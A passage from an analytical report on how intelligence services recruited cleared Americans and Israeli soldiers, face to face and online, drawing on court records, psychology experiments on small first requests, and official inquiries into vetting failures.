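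In August 2001 Fondren went back to the government as a civilian. He became deputy director of the Washington office of Pacific Command, which runs American forces in the Asia-Pacific region, and again held a Top Secret clearance. His direct contact with Lin stopped, but the consulting went on. Kuo and Lin now invented a Taiwanese general as the customer, because they expected Fondren to share more with Taiwan than with China. After Fondren took the Pentagon job, Kuo switched from paying him by check to paying in cash, and Fondren stopped reporting the income.

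Kuo sometimes told Fondren that he did not want classified information. He admitted at the trial that he said this to cultivate Fondren slowly and hoped to get classified information eventually. In September 2007, Kuo asked for a paper on meetings between Pacific Command and China. Fondren opened a classified report at work, copied passages about the agenda into his paper, and emailed the paper to Kuo from home on November 3. The passages were classified Confidential, the lowest level.

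That paper was the basis for his only espionage conviction. The jury acquitted him on two similar counts but found that he had twice lied to the FBI, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The first disclosure the jury considered proven therefore came about ten years after Kuo became his client. Fondren may have disclosed secrets earlier, but Lin and Kuo had still paid for years of material that may have contained none. Few intelligence services would let a human handler spend that long on a source who produced so little.

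### Kuo and Gregg Bergersen

Bergersen was an analyst at the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages American arms sales to other governments. He had a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented material. He was 51 and worried about how to earn a lot of money after he left the government. The Taipei Times (2008) reported that he hoped for a well-paid job with a military contractor and believed that meeting Kuo was his chance to get one.

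The business prospect was partly real. Taiwan was buying a large military communications system from the United States, and Kuo had taken steps to set up two companies to compete for part of the work. Bergersen didn't know that Kuo also reported to a Chinese official. Hourihan's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, the FBI's sworn account of the case, describes their meetings from March 2007 on. By then the two men were friends, so there is no public record of the first favor Kuo asked for.

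| 2007 | What Bergersen provided | What Kuo provided or promised |
|---|---|---|
| March | Classified details of American and Taiwanese communications security, over dinner | Bergersen asked him to arrange a meeting with Taiwanese defense officials |
| April | Ten unclassified publications, in Las Vegas | Poker money, and seats at a show and a concert that cost about $870 for the two of them |
| May | Papers on a military network, one marked for official use only, and a once-secret plan with passages blacked out | Nothing recorded |
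| July | A Secret forecast of arms sales to Taiwan, which Kuo copied by hand | A half-inch fold of cash |
| September | A conference summary with Secret paragraphs | Dinner |

Kuo pressed Bergersen for more sensitive papers over these months, and got them. In May he asked whether Bergersen had an unredacted copy of the plan, and in July he reminded Bergersen several times about the arms sales. But Bergersen had given away classified information in conversation before the first recorded handover of a document. He was more careful with paper than with talk, perhaps because nobody could trace what he said over dinner.

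Bergersen also wanted more from the relationship. In July he told Kuo that if Kuo made him a part owner, he would always "steer" something Kuo's way. The word after "steer" is inaudible, but he presumably meant contracts. He called Kuo "my friend." Kuo secretly recorded at least one of their meetings. After the September dinner, Kuo complained to his go-between that he had spent $710 on Bergersen, and called him an insulting name.

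Kuo pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass defense information to China. According to the Department of Justice's *New Orleans Man Sentenced to More Than 15 Years in Prison* (2008), he also had to forfeit $40,000. Bergersen faced a lesser charge, conspiring to give such information to someone not entitled to it, and was sentenced to 57 months in prison.

### Benjamin Bishop

Bishop, an Army reserve officer who later became a contractor at Pacific Command, was in his late fifties when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference in Hawaii on international defense. She was about thirty years younger. They began a romance in June 2011 and kept it going with emails, phone calls and visits. Freeman (2013), the FBI agent on the case, suggested in *Criminal Complaint* that she might have gone to the conference to look for people with access to secrets, but he based this on his training and experience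 and gave no evidence about her.

The first rule Bishop is known to have broken concerned the relationship itself. In September 2011 he left her off his security questionnaire, which asked about foreign contacts. The following February he requested leave to visit her in Britain and disguised her name as a man's on the form. He went to a briefing on reporting foreign contacts in August 2012, and six months later certified that his answers on the subject hadn't changed. After the first false form, he couldn't tell the truth about her without admitting that he had lied, and each new form made that admission harder.

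In the spring of 2012 Bishop emailed her classified information. Freeman alleged that the message dealt with existing war plans, nuclear weapons and relations with other countries. He also alleged that in phone calls that September Bishop told her about the planned deployment of American nuclear systems, early-warning radars, and how well the United States could detect other countries' missiles. Bishop admitted to less in his guilty plea. According to the Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Pleads Guilty To Communicating Classified National Defense Information*, he admitted sending her Secret information about joint training and planning with South Korea, in an attachment titled "Comments on Extending Deterrence from the Triad." The triad is the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles that carry American nuclear weapons. He also admitted keeping classified documents at home.

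The student told Bishop several times that she did not want classified information. He promised not to give her any but did, and she kept asking about subjects related to his work. Kuo had told Fondren much the same thing as a tactic. Her words alone don't show whether the student was using the same tactic or meant it and was careless about what she asked next.

Her last request, in February 2013, was the only one that looks like an assignment. She asked what Western countries knew about how a particular Chinese naval asset operated. The question had nothing to do with Bishop's job, and he pretended to be an active-duty officer to gain access to classified material on it. He later admitted retrieving a classified photograph for her, according to the Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 87 Months Imprisonment*. The FBI arrested him in March.

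Bishop's lawyer said the case was about love, not espionage, and Bishop was only helping his girlfriend with an assignment, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Makakilo man accused of espionage pleads guilty*. Bishop did not gain financially. While awaiting trial in a halfway house, he contacted her although the court had forbidden it. At sentencing, the judge told him that she "has control over you," the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hawaii defense contractor gets 7 years in military secrets case* reported. Prosecutors never charged her. If she was only a student, the case shows that a lover who takes an interest in someone's work can draw out secrets without any handler planning it.

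### Ana Montes

In the early 1980s, Montes was working at the Justice Department and studying part-time at Johns Hopkins University when she became close friends with Marta Velazquez. Both women opposed American support for the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Prosecutors allege that Velazquez was already working for Cuba and was looking for people who had sensitive jobs or might get them. She has never stood trial. She went to Sweden in 2002, and the ABA Journal's *Law grad's espionage indictment revealed* explains that Sweden's extradition treaty doesn't cover espionage.

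In the summer of 1984 a fellow student asked Montes to meet some friends who needed someone to translate Spanish news articles about Nicaragua into English. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), the "friends" were a Cuban intelligence officer at Cuba's diplomatic mission in New York. At dinner that December, Montes agreed without hesitation to help Nicaragua by working through the Cubans. She also agreed to write a short autobiography and visit Cuba, and secretly went there three months later.

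Translating newspaper articles was legal, and the request gave Montes an easy reason to come to dinner. But she did not need a long series of favors after that, because she already believed American policy was killing innocent people, and the officer offered her a way to act on that belief. The investigators and analysts who studied her case thought her decision was "coolly deliberate." Montes said her sense of moral obligation had persuaded her, and stressed that the Cubans had come to her.

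Like the three men, Montes had a clearance before anyone recruited her. The Justice Department had found her eligible for Top Secret and compartmented information in 1980. But the classified material she handled was narrow and mostly historical, so her job didn't give her the secrets Cuba badly wanted. Velazquez is a better example of someone recruited before being cleared, if the indictment is right. She allegedly began conspiring with Cuba in 1983. In 1989 she joined the US Agency for International Development, where she held a Top Secret clearance and worked in the embassies in Nicaragua and Guatemala.

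It is unclear who chose the Defense Intelligence Agency for Montes. She always denied that the Cubans had sent her there, but during plea negotiations her lawyer told the government that the Cubans had directed her to apply and helped with the application. The Department of Justice's *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee with Conspiracy to Commit Espionage* also alleges that Velazquez helped her get the job. Neither her account nor her lawyer's is disinterested, since her denial fits her picture of herself as an equal partner and her lawyer was trying to secure a deal.

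She was already trained as a source when she started at the agency in September 1985, so Cuba could benefit from her whole career there, whereas Kuo was limited to what Bergersen's existing job allowed him to see. Recruiting someone early also has drawbacks. She might never have been hired, and the Cubans would have had to wait years to find out how useful she would become.

Montes took no pay and said she would have refused it. She met her handlers every two or three weeks, usually in restaurants, and described them as thoughtful and sensitive to her needs. She decided what to tell them and reported only on countries she cared about. She memorized classified information rather than carrying documents out. When she and her friend parted ways in about 1988, the Cubans made a point of assuring her that they still had full confidence in her.

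In 1990 Nicaraguan voters replaced the government that Montes had set out to protect. She later called it ironic that the agency gave her the Nicaragua portfolio that same year. She had lost her original reason for spying, but she continued and came to believe that Cuba needed her to protect it from an American invasion. Belief in the cause had been enough to recruit her, but by then she also had a double life, handlers who respected her, and years of sacrifice to justify.

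### What the cases have in common

| | Fondren | Bergersen | Bishop | Montes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Holiday visit home, early 1990s | Introduction to a businessman | Defense conference | Fellow student |
| Earliest known request | Paid opinion papers | Unknown | Questions about his field | Translating news articles |
| Innocent description | Research, then advice for Taiwan | Helping Taiwan and his own future business | Help with her studies | Helping Nicaragua |
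| Main reward | Fees and a trip to China | Entertainment, cash and the hope of a job | The relationship | Moral purpose and comradeship |
| First disclosure or agreement on record | November 2007 | March 2007 | Spring 2012 | December 1984 |

All four had a description of what they were doing that made it sound acceptable, and it usually had some truth in it. Fondren did write papers, Kuo was looking for business in Taiwan, and Bishop's girlfriend was a graduate student. An outright invention is easier to see through and gives the person less to justify himself with later.

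Small first requests are clear only in Fondren's case. A better example is the ring that Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant in West Germany, ran for Hungarian intelligence. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) describes how Conrad first had Sergeant Roderick Ramsay photograph people he was meeting and carry money across a border, and only later asked him for classified documents. Conrad was also testing whether he could rely on Ramsay, so small requests can be useful to a recruiter even if they don't change anyone's mind.

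Each of the four also seems to have valued the relationship for more than the money. Fondren had Kuo as a houseguest, and the FBI arrested Kuo in Fondren's house. Kuo's remark about Bergersen shows that the feeling was not necessarily mutual, but it didn't have to be as long as Bergersen never heard the remark.

The cases give less support to the idea that handlers cut people off from their colleagues. Sharon Scranage's handler did that, but there is no sign that Kuo or the Chinese student did. Bishop hid his girlfriend from his employer on his own initiative. Montes avoided office parties, rarely invited colleagues home and said she had given up a normal life, partly because she was a private person with a secret to keep. In these cases, secrecy itself isolated people. Once Bergersen had something to hide, Kuo was one of the few people he could discuss it with.

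This gradual approach evidently fails much of the time, though nobody has published how often. Hourihan mentions that Kuo had cultivated several current and former government employees, yet prosecutors charged only Bergersen and Fondren. Conrad tried to interest at least four Army colleagues in an illegal way of making money, and none of them reported him. The people who said no had also had friendly conversations and received modest requests.

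### Experiments on small first requests

A well-known experiment supports commitment, one of the six principles in Burkett's RASCLS. For *Compliance without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in California and asked them a few questions about the soap they used. A few days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through the cupboards and listing everything. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who had not been called before.

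In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked homeowners to put up a large, ugly sign about careful driving in the front yard. Only 17 percent agreed when this was the first request. Among those who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks earlier, 76 percent agreed. Even signing a petition on an unrelated subject raised the figure to nearly half, although a different person made the second request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favor start to see themselves as someone who does such things. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

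Later research found a much smaller effect. Beaman and colleagues (1983), in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, pooled the existing studies and found a small average effect, though nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure*, argued that several processes are at work and some cancel out others. For example, people may feel they have already done their share, especially if the same person comes back at once with a bigger request. When Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine decades later, their results resembled it only slightly. The effect is probably real, but it is unlikely to come close to the jump from 17 to 76 percent.

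Payment also makes it harder to apply this to espionage. If the effect depends on how people see themselves, paying for the first favor should weaken it, because someone who is paid can attribute his behavior to the money. Reviews of the experiments have found roughly that. Fondren was selling papers from the start, so his case may have a simpler explanation, which is that his customer paid more for sensitive material. Bishop and Montes did their favors without pay, which makes them more like the women in California.

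Experiments on dishonesty are more relevant than experiments on favors, but their results conflict. In *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh et al., 2015), people who could cheat for money over several rounds cheated more in the end if the temptation had grown step by step than if it appeared suddenly. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis et al., 2017) found the opposite in a game about bribing an official. More players chose serious bribery when the chance came all at once than when they could begin with a minor form of it. One possible reason is that doing something bad once is easier to excuse than doing it repeatedly. Montes's decision over a single dinner would fit the second result better than the first.

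Like the other research behind RASCLS, these experiments are very different from espionage. But they have a major advantage over case files because the researchers chose at random who would receive the small request first. In a real recruitment, a handler drops the people who refuse small favors and continues with those who agree, so every successful case seems to show small steps leading to large ones, even if the steps only revealed who was already willing.

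Unlike a homeowner who can take down a small yard sign he regrets, Bergersen could not take back what he said in March. Small steps in espionage may therefore keep a person involved through fear of exposure, even if they hardly change how he sees himself. This fear would better explain why a source continues than why he takes his first illegal step.

### How much did Bergersen choose?

People sometimes call this kind of recruitment "grooming". The word is best known from child abuse, where an adult wins a child's trust and gets the child used to small violations before larger ones. Applied to an adult with a clearance, it can mean that gradual steps made him more likely to spy, or that they left him unable to see what he was doing or unable to refuse.

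The second meaning does not fit Bergersen. On July 10, 2007, he told Kuo on the phone that the arms sales information was all classified and they had to be very careful. Four days later, in a rental car that the FBI had bugged, he said he was very reluctant to let Kuo have the information. He said that if it fell into the wrong hands he would be fired, and added, "I'd go to jail." He repeated this on the way to the airport and said he wanted "no fingerprints." He had already promised in April to deny everything if anyone asked. In August he told Kuo he was keeping some of the cash out of the bank so there would be no record of it.

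In July, Bergersen let Kuo read the document and take notes but wouldn't let him keep it, and planned to destroy it afterwards. Kuo then spent about an hour in a hotel restaurant copying parts of it almost word for word. The arrangement protected Bergersen from having a stray document traced to him. It may also have let him feel that he hadn't handed anything over, although the information in Kuo's notes was just as secret.

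We can't know from the recording what Bergersen would have said if Kuo had asked for a Secret document on the day they met. He might well have refused, so the slow approach may have mattered a great deal. By July, if he stopped, he also risked losing the money, a possible job, and Kuo's silence about what he had already done. That put some pressure on him, but he still had a choice. Kuo made no threats in the published conversations, and Bergersen himself raised the danger of prison before going ahead.

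He didn't know who would really get the information. He thought he was helping Taiwan, a friendly government that was buying the American equipment anyway. Kuo and Lin told Fondren a similar story, which suggests that they thought the recipient's identity mattered at least as much as the size of each request. It mattered less in law. Fondren argued on appeal that he could not have passed secrets to a foreign agent because the Taiwanese general did not exist. Faber answered that Fondren had reason to believe the information was going to some foreign government, and the law didn't require him to know which one.

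Fondren also had a chance to get out. In August 2007, about three months before he wrote the paper he was convicted over, FBI agents visited him on a pretext and asked him to keep the conversation to himself. He brought up Kuo and told them about his business contacts in Taiwan and China, but left out the papers and the documents. Two days later he emailed Kuo to warn him that the FBI might visit him unannounced too.

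## Recruitment by handlers met only online

Strangers online contacted the enlisted American servicemen Korbein Schultz, Jinchao Wei and Bryce Pedicini, who supplied military material for money and went to prison. Their handlers apparently never met them and had to work through messages and payments, whereas Tai Shen Kuo could take Gregg Bergersen to dinner and Benjamin Bishop's girlfriend could visit him. Since 2024, Israel has also charged a number of soldiers with working for Iranian handlers they knew from messaging apps. These cases come closest to testing whether a handler has to be physically present, but they include only people who agreed to help.

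### Korbein Schultz

Schultz was a sergeant and intelligence analyst in an Army infantry battalion, where he looked after classified documents and trained other soldiers to handle them. According to the Justice Department's announcement of his sentence, someone contacted him through a website for freelance work shortly after he received a clearance for Top Secret and compartmented information. The contact claimed to live in Hong Kong and to work for a geopolitical consulting firm that would pay for analysis.

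The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz* (2024), dates each request. Schultz later admitted all the charges, according to the department's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy*. Many of the documents were labeled "controlled unclassified information," meaning they were not secret but the government restricts who may see them.

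| 2022 | What the contact asked for or offered | What Schultz did |
|---|---|---|
| June 25 | A paper on what the war in Ukraine could teach the United States about defending Taiwan | Sent a draft on July 6 and received $200 |
| July 12 | Material that was not public; anything from open sources would pay less | Had already proposed a long-term partnership on July 8 |
| July 26–27 | Performance data on HIMARS, a rocket launcher, with more money for "internal-only" material | Sent two documents, at least one of them from a government computer |
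| August 2 | Exclusive material, ideally classified | Sent a restricted document on the security of command posts the next day |
| August 4 | Documents with official markings | Photographed restricted manuals on a rescue helicopter and the F-22 fighter |
| August 12–15 | About $1,000 for each restricted document | Promised to look for more |
| August 25 | Classified material on China, for higher pay | Promised "an abundance of information" |
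| September 27 | A third person to join them | Said the next day that a friend was interested |

Schultz sent his first restricted document four weeks after his first payment. James Fondren also began by writing papers for pay, but his first proven disclosure came about ten years later.

These steps may not have changed Schultz much, although they resemble the small commitments in Burkett's account of recruitment. He asked for a long-term partnership after a single $200 payment, before the contact had asked for anything improper. After that, the contact mostly told him what each kind of document was worth. When the contact said one document would earn more if it contained classified information, Schultz replied, "I hope so! I need to get my other BMW back!"

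He also seems to have enjoyed it. He told the contact that he wished he could be "Jason Bourne," the film spy, and that he had thought of moving to Hong Kong to work for the contact in person.

Between July 2022 and October 2023, Schultz received 14 payments totaling about $42,000, which he and his contact agreed to describe as "car customization." In return he sent at least 92 documents, at about $450 per document. The contact kept asking for classified material but seems to have received little or none. Schultz said one file was really "c..." despite its name, and the indictment doesn't identify any other document he sent as classified. In February 2023 he signed a memorandum acknowledging that he must report, within 24 hours, any unauthorized person who asked him for classified information. The next month he explained to the contact that such material was harder to find.

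The friend was another Army intelligence analyst, assigned to the American command responsible for the Indo-Pacific, so he had better access. Schultz and the contact agreed to recruit him in a "nice and slow fashion." The friend supplied a paper on lessons the command had learned, which the contact dismissed as "too simple." It is unclear from the indictment whether the friend knew who would receive his paper.

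The contact had not been slow with Schultz. The approach to the friend was probably slower partly because the friend could report Schultz, whom the FBI could easily arrest, whereas Schultz could do little harm to a stranger in China. Schultz and the contact may also have thought that the friend, who had not been looking for paid work, would need more persuading.

In May 2023 the contact suggested meeting at a Formula 1 race overseas and offered to make Schultz a "senior partner" with a signing bonus. The indictment mentions no such meeting. That August they discussed the arrest of two Navy sailors accused of working for Chinese intelligence, and the contact said they needed to be more careful. Schultz took another $4,500 in October. The FBI arrested him in March 2024, nearly two years after their first exchange, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

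### Jinchao Wei

Wei, one of those two sailors, held a security clearance and was a machinist's mate on the USS *Essex*, an amphibious assault ship based in San Diego. Prosecutors announced the charges against both sailors on August 3, 2023, according to CBS News.

The Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying* summarizes the trial evidence. On February 14, 2022, a Chinese intelligence officer contacted the sailor, Wei, on social media, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. Eight days later, Wei told a friend in the Navy that he thought he was "on the radar of a China intelligence organization." He said the stranger was "extremely suspicious" and had offered him $500 to walk along the pier every day and see which ships were there. He called this "quite obviously" espionage.

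A friend suggested that Wei delete the contact. The next day Wei moved his conversation with the contact to an encrypted app he thought was safer, and began spying.

Over the following year and a half, Wei sent the officer photographs and videos of the *Essex*, descriptions of its defensive weapons and mechanical problems, and the locations of other ships. He also sold about 60 technical and operating manuals, at least 30 of them in one batch. They covered systems such as steering, weapons control and the aircraft elevators, and many had export-control warnings on the cover. Wei sent in handwritten receipts to be paid. He earned more than $12,000, or about $700 a month.

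His reasons for continuing are unclear. Prosecutors said he did it for profit, which was surely part of the reason, but $700 a month is little for a crime that can bring life in prison. His move to a safer app suggests he worried more about getting caught than about whether spying was wrong. He may also have become attached to the officer, whom he called "Big Brother Andy" and who gave him a computer and a phone and offered him and his mother a trip to China. But "big brother" is also an ordinary polite form of address in Chinese, so the nickname is weak evidence of attachment.

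Wei's case is difficult to explain as deception, because the cover story failed within about a week and he carried on anyway. The Navy had recently trained him to recognize how foreign governments recruit people, and he recognized this approach immediately. He also read a Justice Department press release about another sailor convicted of espionage.

The FBI arrested him in August 2023 as he arrived for work. When agents asked how he would describe what he had been doing with the officer, he answered, "espionage." In August 2025 a jury convicted him on six counts, including espionage, and acquitted him of naturalization fraud. In January 2026 a judge sentenced him to 16 years and eight months in prison.

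### Bryce Pedicini

Pedicini was a Navy chief who specialized in Aegis, the system that controls a warship's air and missile defenses. Much of the trial record is classified, but the Navy has released redacted filings from both sides, beginning with the Navy-Marine Corps Trial Judiciary's *Government Motion for ex parte Review and Authorization of Summary of Records* (2024).

On October 24, 2022, someone claiming to be a defense researcher from Japan wrote to him on Facebook. In the first message, this person offered him money for information. The person also said they would pay more for more valuable and sensitive information, and asked specifically for classified material.

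For months Pedicini didn't send any classified documents, or at least prosecutors never proved that he did. He wrote papers with titles like "article 1112," and told investigators that he had compiled them from Google and Wikipedia. The researcher complained that he was sending only public information and asked for documents with classification markings. Prosecutors said the researcher sent him a document marked "secret" as an example of what to look for.

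Pedicini was at a training command in Norfolk, Virginia, when this began. In April 2023 he joined the destroyer USS *Higgins* in Japan, and on April 25 he signed a form acknowledging that he had to report foreign contacts and requests for classified information. On May 8 he photographed material on a terminal of the military's network for secret information and sent the pictures to the researcher. Investigators detained him on May 19.

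He sent the photographs more than six months after the first message, but persuading him may not have taken that long. He sent them less than two weeks after signing the ship's security form, so he may have been waiting for something to sell. He also needed money. His bank records showed that he took out several loans in the months before the first message and more while in contact with the researcher. The researcher paid him through PayPal, but the public filings don't give the amounts.

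WHRO's *Former Hampton Roads sailor receives 18 years in prison for attempted espionage* (2024) reported that the sailor's lawyers told the court he believed he was writing for a client in Japan. His interview with the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) should have been the best evidence of what he believed, but the camera's batteries ran out after 80 minutes. On the recording, he said the client might well be a Japanese research company and that sending things he had found on Google was "fine." According to an investigator's summary of the unrecorded part, he said he was sure his contacts were not who they claimed to be and guessed that they were "Japanese working for the Chinese."

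Both accounts could be true, because he might have admitted more as the interview went on. But according to the summary, he also said that the contact had been asking for classified information for the past year. The first message was less than seven months old, so either he misspoke or the investigator misremembered.

The defense wanted to call the researcher as a witness because the researcher had said the papers contained only public information. Prosecutors replied that they could not find this person. Navy Times' *Inside the trial of a former chief convicted of attempted espionage* (2024) concluded that apparently nobody involved in the trial knew who the researcher was. One government body had relevant records, but after the judge ordered it to disclose them, it claimed secrecy in April 2024, and prosecutors offered a summary instead.

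Later that month the judge, sitting without a jury, convicted Pedicini of attempted espionage and two lesser violations. WHRO's *A former Hampton Roads sailor was convicted of spying* says the judge acquitted him of seven espionage counts, most of them about his time in Virginia. The conviction therefore seems to rest on the photographs rather than the papers. He received 18 years in prison.

### Iranian handlers and Israeli soldiers

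Iran has recruited Israelis online in much larger numbers, and many of them had no access to secrets. The first errands were often trivial. According to New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram To Spy for Iran*, handlers writing in Hebrew asked one young man to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it, and another to film a hotel lobby. Nearly all of these recruits earned a few hundred dollars at most. Giving out such errands lets a handler see which recruits will follow instructions, and gives recruits a reason to expect payment next time, even though the errands produce no intelligence.

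The clearest example of errands becoming military tasks is a case from May 2026, when Israel charged three soldiers and a civilian with spying for Iran. Iranian handlers had allegedly recruited them as minors and stayed in touch after they joined the army, according to Shafaq News' *Israel charges 4 with spying for Iran* (2026). They allegedly photographed train stations, shopping centers and security cameras, and later the air force technical school where some of them were studying. The task hardly changed, but it became much more serious once the recruits were in the military. Cuba benefited similarly from recruiting Ana Montes before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, though its officers chose her far more carefully.

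Two Israeli air force technicians charged in 2026 told investigators that their Iranian contacts dropped them after they refused missions involving weapons, according to i24NEWS's *Two IDF Air Force technicians charged with spying for Iran*. One had allegedly already passed on training material about fighter jets. The authorities say both later tried to renew the contact for money, so they apparently objected to violence and not to working for Iran.

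The most detailed allegations concern a soldier arrested in September 2026. i24NEWS's *Israeli soldier charged with passing sensitive military information to Iranian operatives* (2026) reports that he was in contact with Iran for about a year, knew his handler was Iranian, and received cryptocurrency. Prosecutors accuse him of reporting alert levels and the coordinates of bases, and of photographing missile interceptors and American refueling aircraft. He also allegedly passed on details about fellow soldiers and commanders, knowing the handler would try to recruit them. Prosecutors say he shared a Telegram group for Israelis about to enlist, which the handler joined.

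Several handlers used one soldier to reach others. In July 2026 prosecutors charged a man who had served in a classified unit. *Israeli who served in classified IDF unit charged with spying for Iran* (Cohen and Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that his contact openly claimed to be from Iranian intelligence and asked him to recruit another soldier. JNS's *Israeli who served in secret IDF unit charged with espionage for Iran* reports that his lawyer called the whole thing "an ill-conceived joke." Schultz's contact had also asked for another source. An online handler can't meet a source's friends, so he has to rely on the source to find out who might be willing.

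At least one suspect, Yuri Eliaspov, a reservist who had served in an Iron Dome air-defense unit, is accused of passing classified information about air defenses to Iran, according to JNS's *Two IDF reservists arrested for allegedly spying for Iran*. These accounts are mostly accusations by the police, prosecutors and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, and a trial may change them.

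The number of cases depends on what one counts. Ynet's *IDF soldier accused of spying for Iran, gave information for money* reported 27 cases and 42 people indicted since the conflict with Iran began, and Crissy's *Spies among us* later reported 35 cases since September 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Shin Bet's annual report counted 120 separate Iranian spying incidents that the agency had thwarted in 2025, a rise of 400 percent on 2024, which followed another rise of 400 percent the year before. Taken literally, these percentages imply about 24 incidents in 2024 and five in 2023. An incident is evidently a broader category than a case that ends in charges.

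More people were charged in 2026, but in August Ynet still put the number of arrests since September 2024 at "dozens." None of these counts shows how many of the accused were soldiers. The steep rise probably reflects both a real Iranian effort, which grew after the June 2025 war, and closer attention by the Shin Bet.

### Comparison with face-to-face recruitment

| | Schultz | Wei | Pedicini |
|---|---|---|---|
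| First contact | By June 2022, on a freelance-work site | February 14, 2022, on social media | October 24, 2022, on Facebook |
| Cover story | Consulting firm | Naval enthusiast at a Chinese shipbuilder | Japanese defense researcher |
| Time until he sent restricted material | About two months | Weeks | Six and a half months |
| Known pay | About $42,000 | More than $12,000 | Not public |
| Main material | At least 92 documents, few if any classified | About 60 manuals | Photographs from a secret network |
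| Arrest or detention | March 2024 | August 2023 | May 2023 |
| Sentence | 7 years | 16 years, 8 months | 18 years |

The online handlers asked for restricted material much sooner than Kuo did. This may have more to do with their lower risk than with how persuasive they were. Kuo lived in the United States and could have gone to prison if Fondren reported him, so he had good reason to find out first how Fondren would react. Someone writing from abroad under a false name risks only a blocked account, and can ask at once and move on if the answer is no. Some of the patience in traditional recruitment therefore protected the handler, and it is hard to tell how much was needed to win over the source.

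Pay was modest in both groups. Schultz earned more than most known American spies, many of whom received nothing. Bergersen took cash from his handler, while online handlers paid through PayPal and cryptocurrency. Online payments look easy to arrange, but PayPal gave prosecutors a record of every payment to Pedicini, and Facebook gave them his messages.

Handlers who met their sources only online generally got less valuable secrets. Schultz and Wei mostly supplied manuals and other documents from restricted but unclassified systems, whereas Bishop and Montes both passed classified information. This may be because strangers online attract junior people who need money. Secret networks are also separate from the internet, so a source has to photograph or copy the material and carry it out, which is riskier than downloading a manual. Montes memorized secrets and repeated them in person, which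 would be harder to do in a chat. Leaking unclassified manuals can still do serious damage, and the ones Wei passed were enough for an espionage conviction.

All three men were in custody within about two years of the first message, whereas Montes spied for more than 16 years. These cases don't show that sources recruited online are caught sooner. Bishop met his girlfriend in person and lasted no longer than Schultz, and the comparison leaves out anyone still undetected. It is also unclear how the Navy found out about Pedicini, so his case doesn't show that online contact gave him away.

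Several of the handlers tried to arrange a meeting, though none seems to have needed one to get material or to keep receiving it for a year or more. Schultz's contact proposed the Formula 1 race, Wei's handler offered the trip to China, and the Israeli soldier arrested in September 2026 was allegedly offered $200,000 to travel to Iran. The handlers may have wanted to train or test their sources, to bind them more closely, or only to reward them. The offers suggest that experienced services still think meeting a source is worth a good deal of money.

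The three American cases also provide little evidence about whether messages can win over a reluctant person. Schultz wanted more work after one payment, Wei knew within days that he was dealing with espionage, and Pedicini kept writing to a stranger who had asked him for classified information. None of the three volunteered, but they needed much less persuading than Jerry Whitworth apparently did.

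### Approaches that came to nothing

Court records cannot show how many people ignored a similar message, replied once and stopped, or reported it. NCIS told WHRO that foreign adversaries increasingly use requests for research papers to obtain defense information, but gave no figures.

In 2021 Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British nationals over five years. In October 2023 MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese operatives had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. These figures presumably include many people without clearances, and they don't show how many replied. They are also estimates, since someone who deletes a message usually has no reason to tell MI5 about it.

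Even so, they suggest that failure is normal and that it matters much less to an online handler than to someone like Kuo. If only one in a thousand of McCallum's 20,000 people had agreed to help, China would have gained 20 sources. The real rate could be far higher or lower, and would depend partly on how much effort went into each conversation. A human handler can't write patiently to thousands of people at once, but AI might remove that limit by writing the messages.

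Many failed approaches go unrecorded. Wei's friend saw the danger immediately and gave him good advice. If Wei had taken it, the approach would probably have left only a deleted contact and a conversation between two sailors.

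## What official inquiries found that vetting had missed

Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes kept their clearances for years while spying. In each case, someone who knew the spy reported a suspicion at least four years before the arrest. Inspectors later reviewed the files to find out why nobody had stopped them.

The official inquiries had much better access than journalists or academics. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) relied heavily on an internal CIA inquiry that had interviewed more than 300 people. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) is a 31-page public summary of a 674-page classified report on Hanssen. Inspectors interviewed Montes herself for the Department of Defense Office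 of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005), though censors blacked out much of the published version. The investigators in all three cases already knew that the person was a spy, so some of the signs they list look clearer than they did at the time.

Vetting failed in three ways. Some checks took place before the person had thought of spying, so there was nothing to find. In other cases, colleagues saw signs but told nobody who could act on them. Sometimes a colleague reported a suspicion, but the investigation stalled or produced no result.

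| | Ames (CIA) | Hanssen (FBI) | Montes (DIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry check | 1962 | 1976 | 1980 at the Justice Department, 1985–86 at the DIA |
| Began spying | 1985 | 1979 | 1984 |
| Later background checks | 1983, 1991 | 1996 | 1991, 1996–97 |
| Polygraph tests | 1962, 1976, 1986, 1991 | None | One, by 1994 |
| Warning from someone close | November 1989 | August 1990 | April 1996 |
| Arrest | February 1994 | February 2001 | September 2001 |

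### Nothing to find at entry

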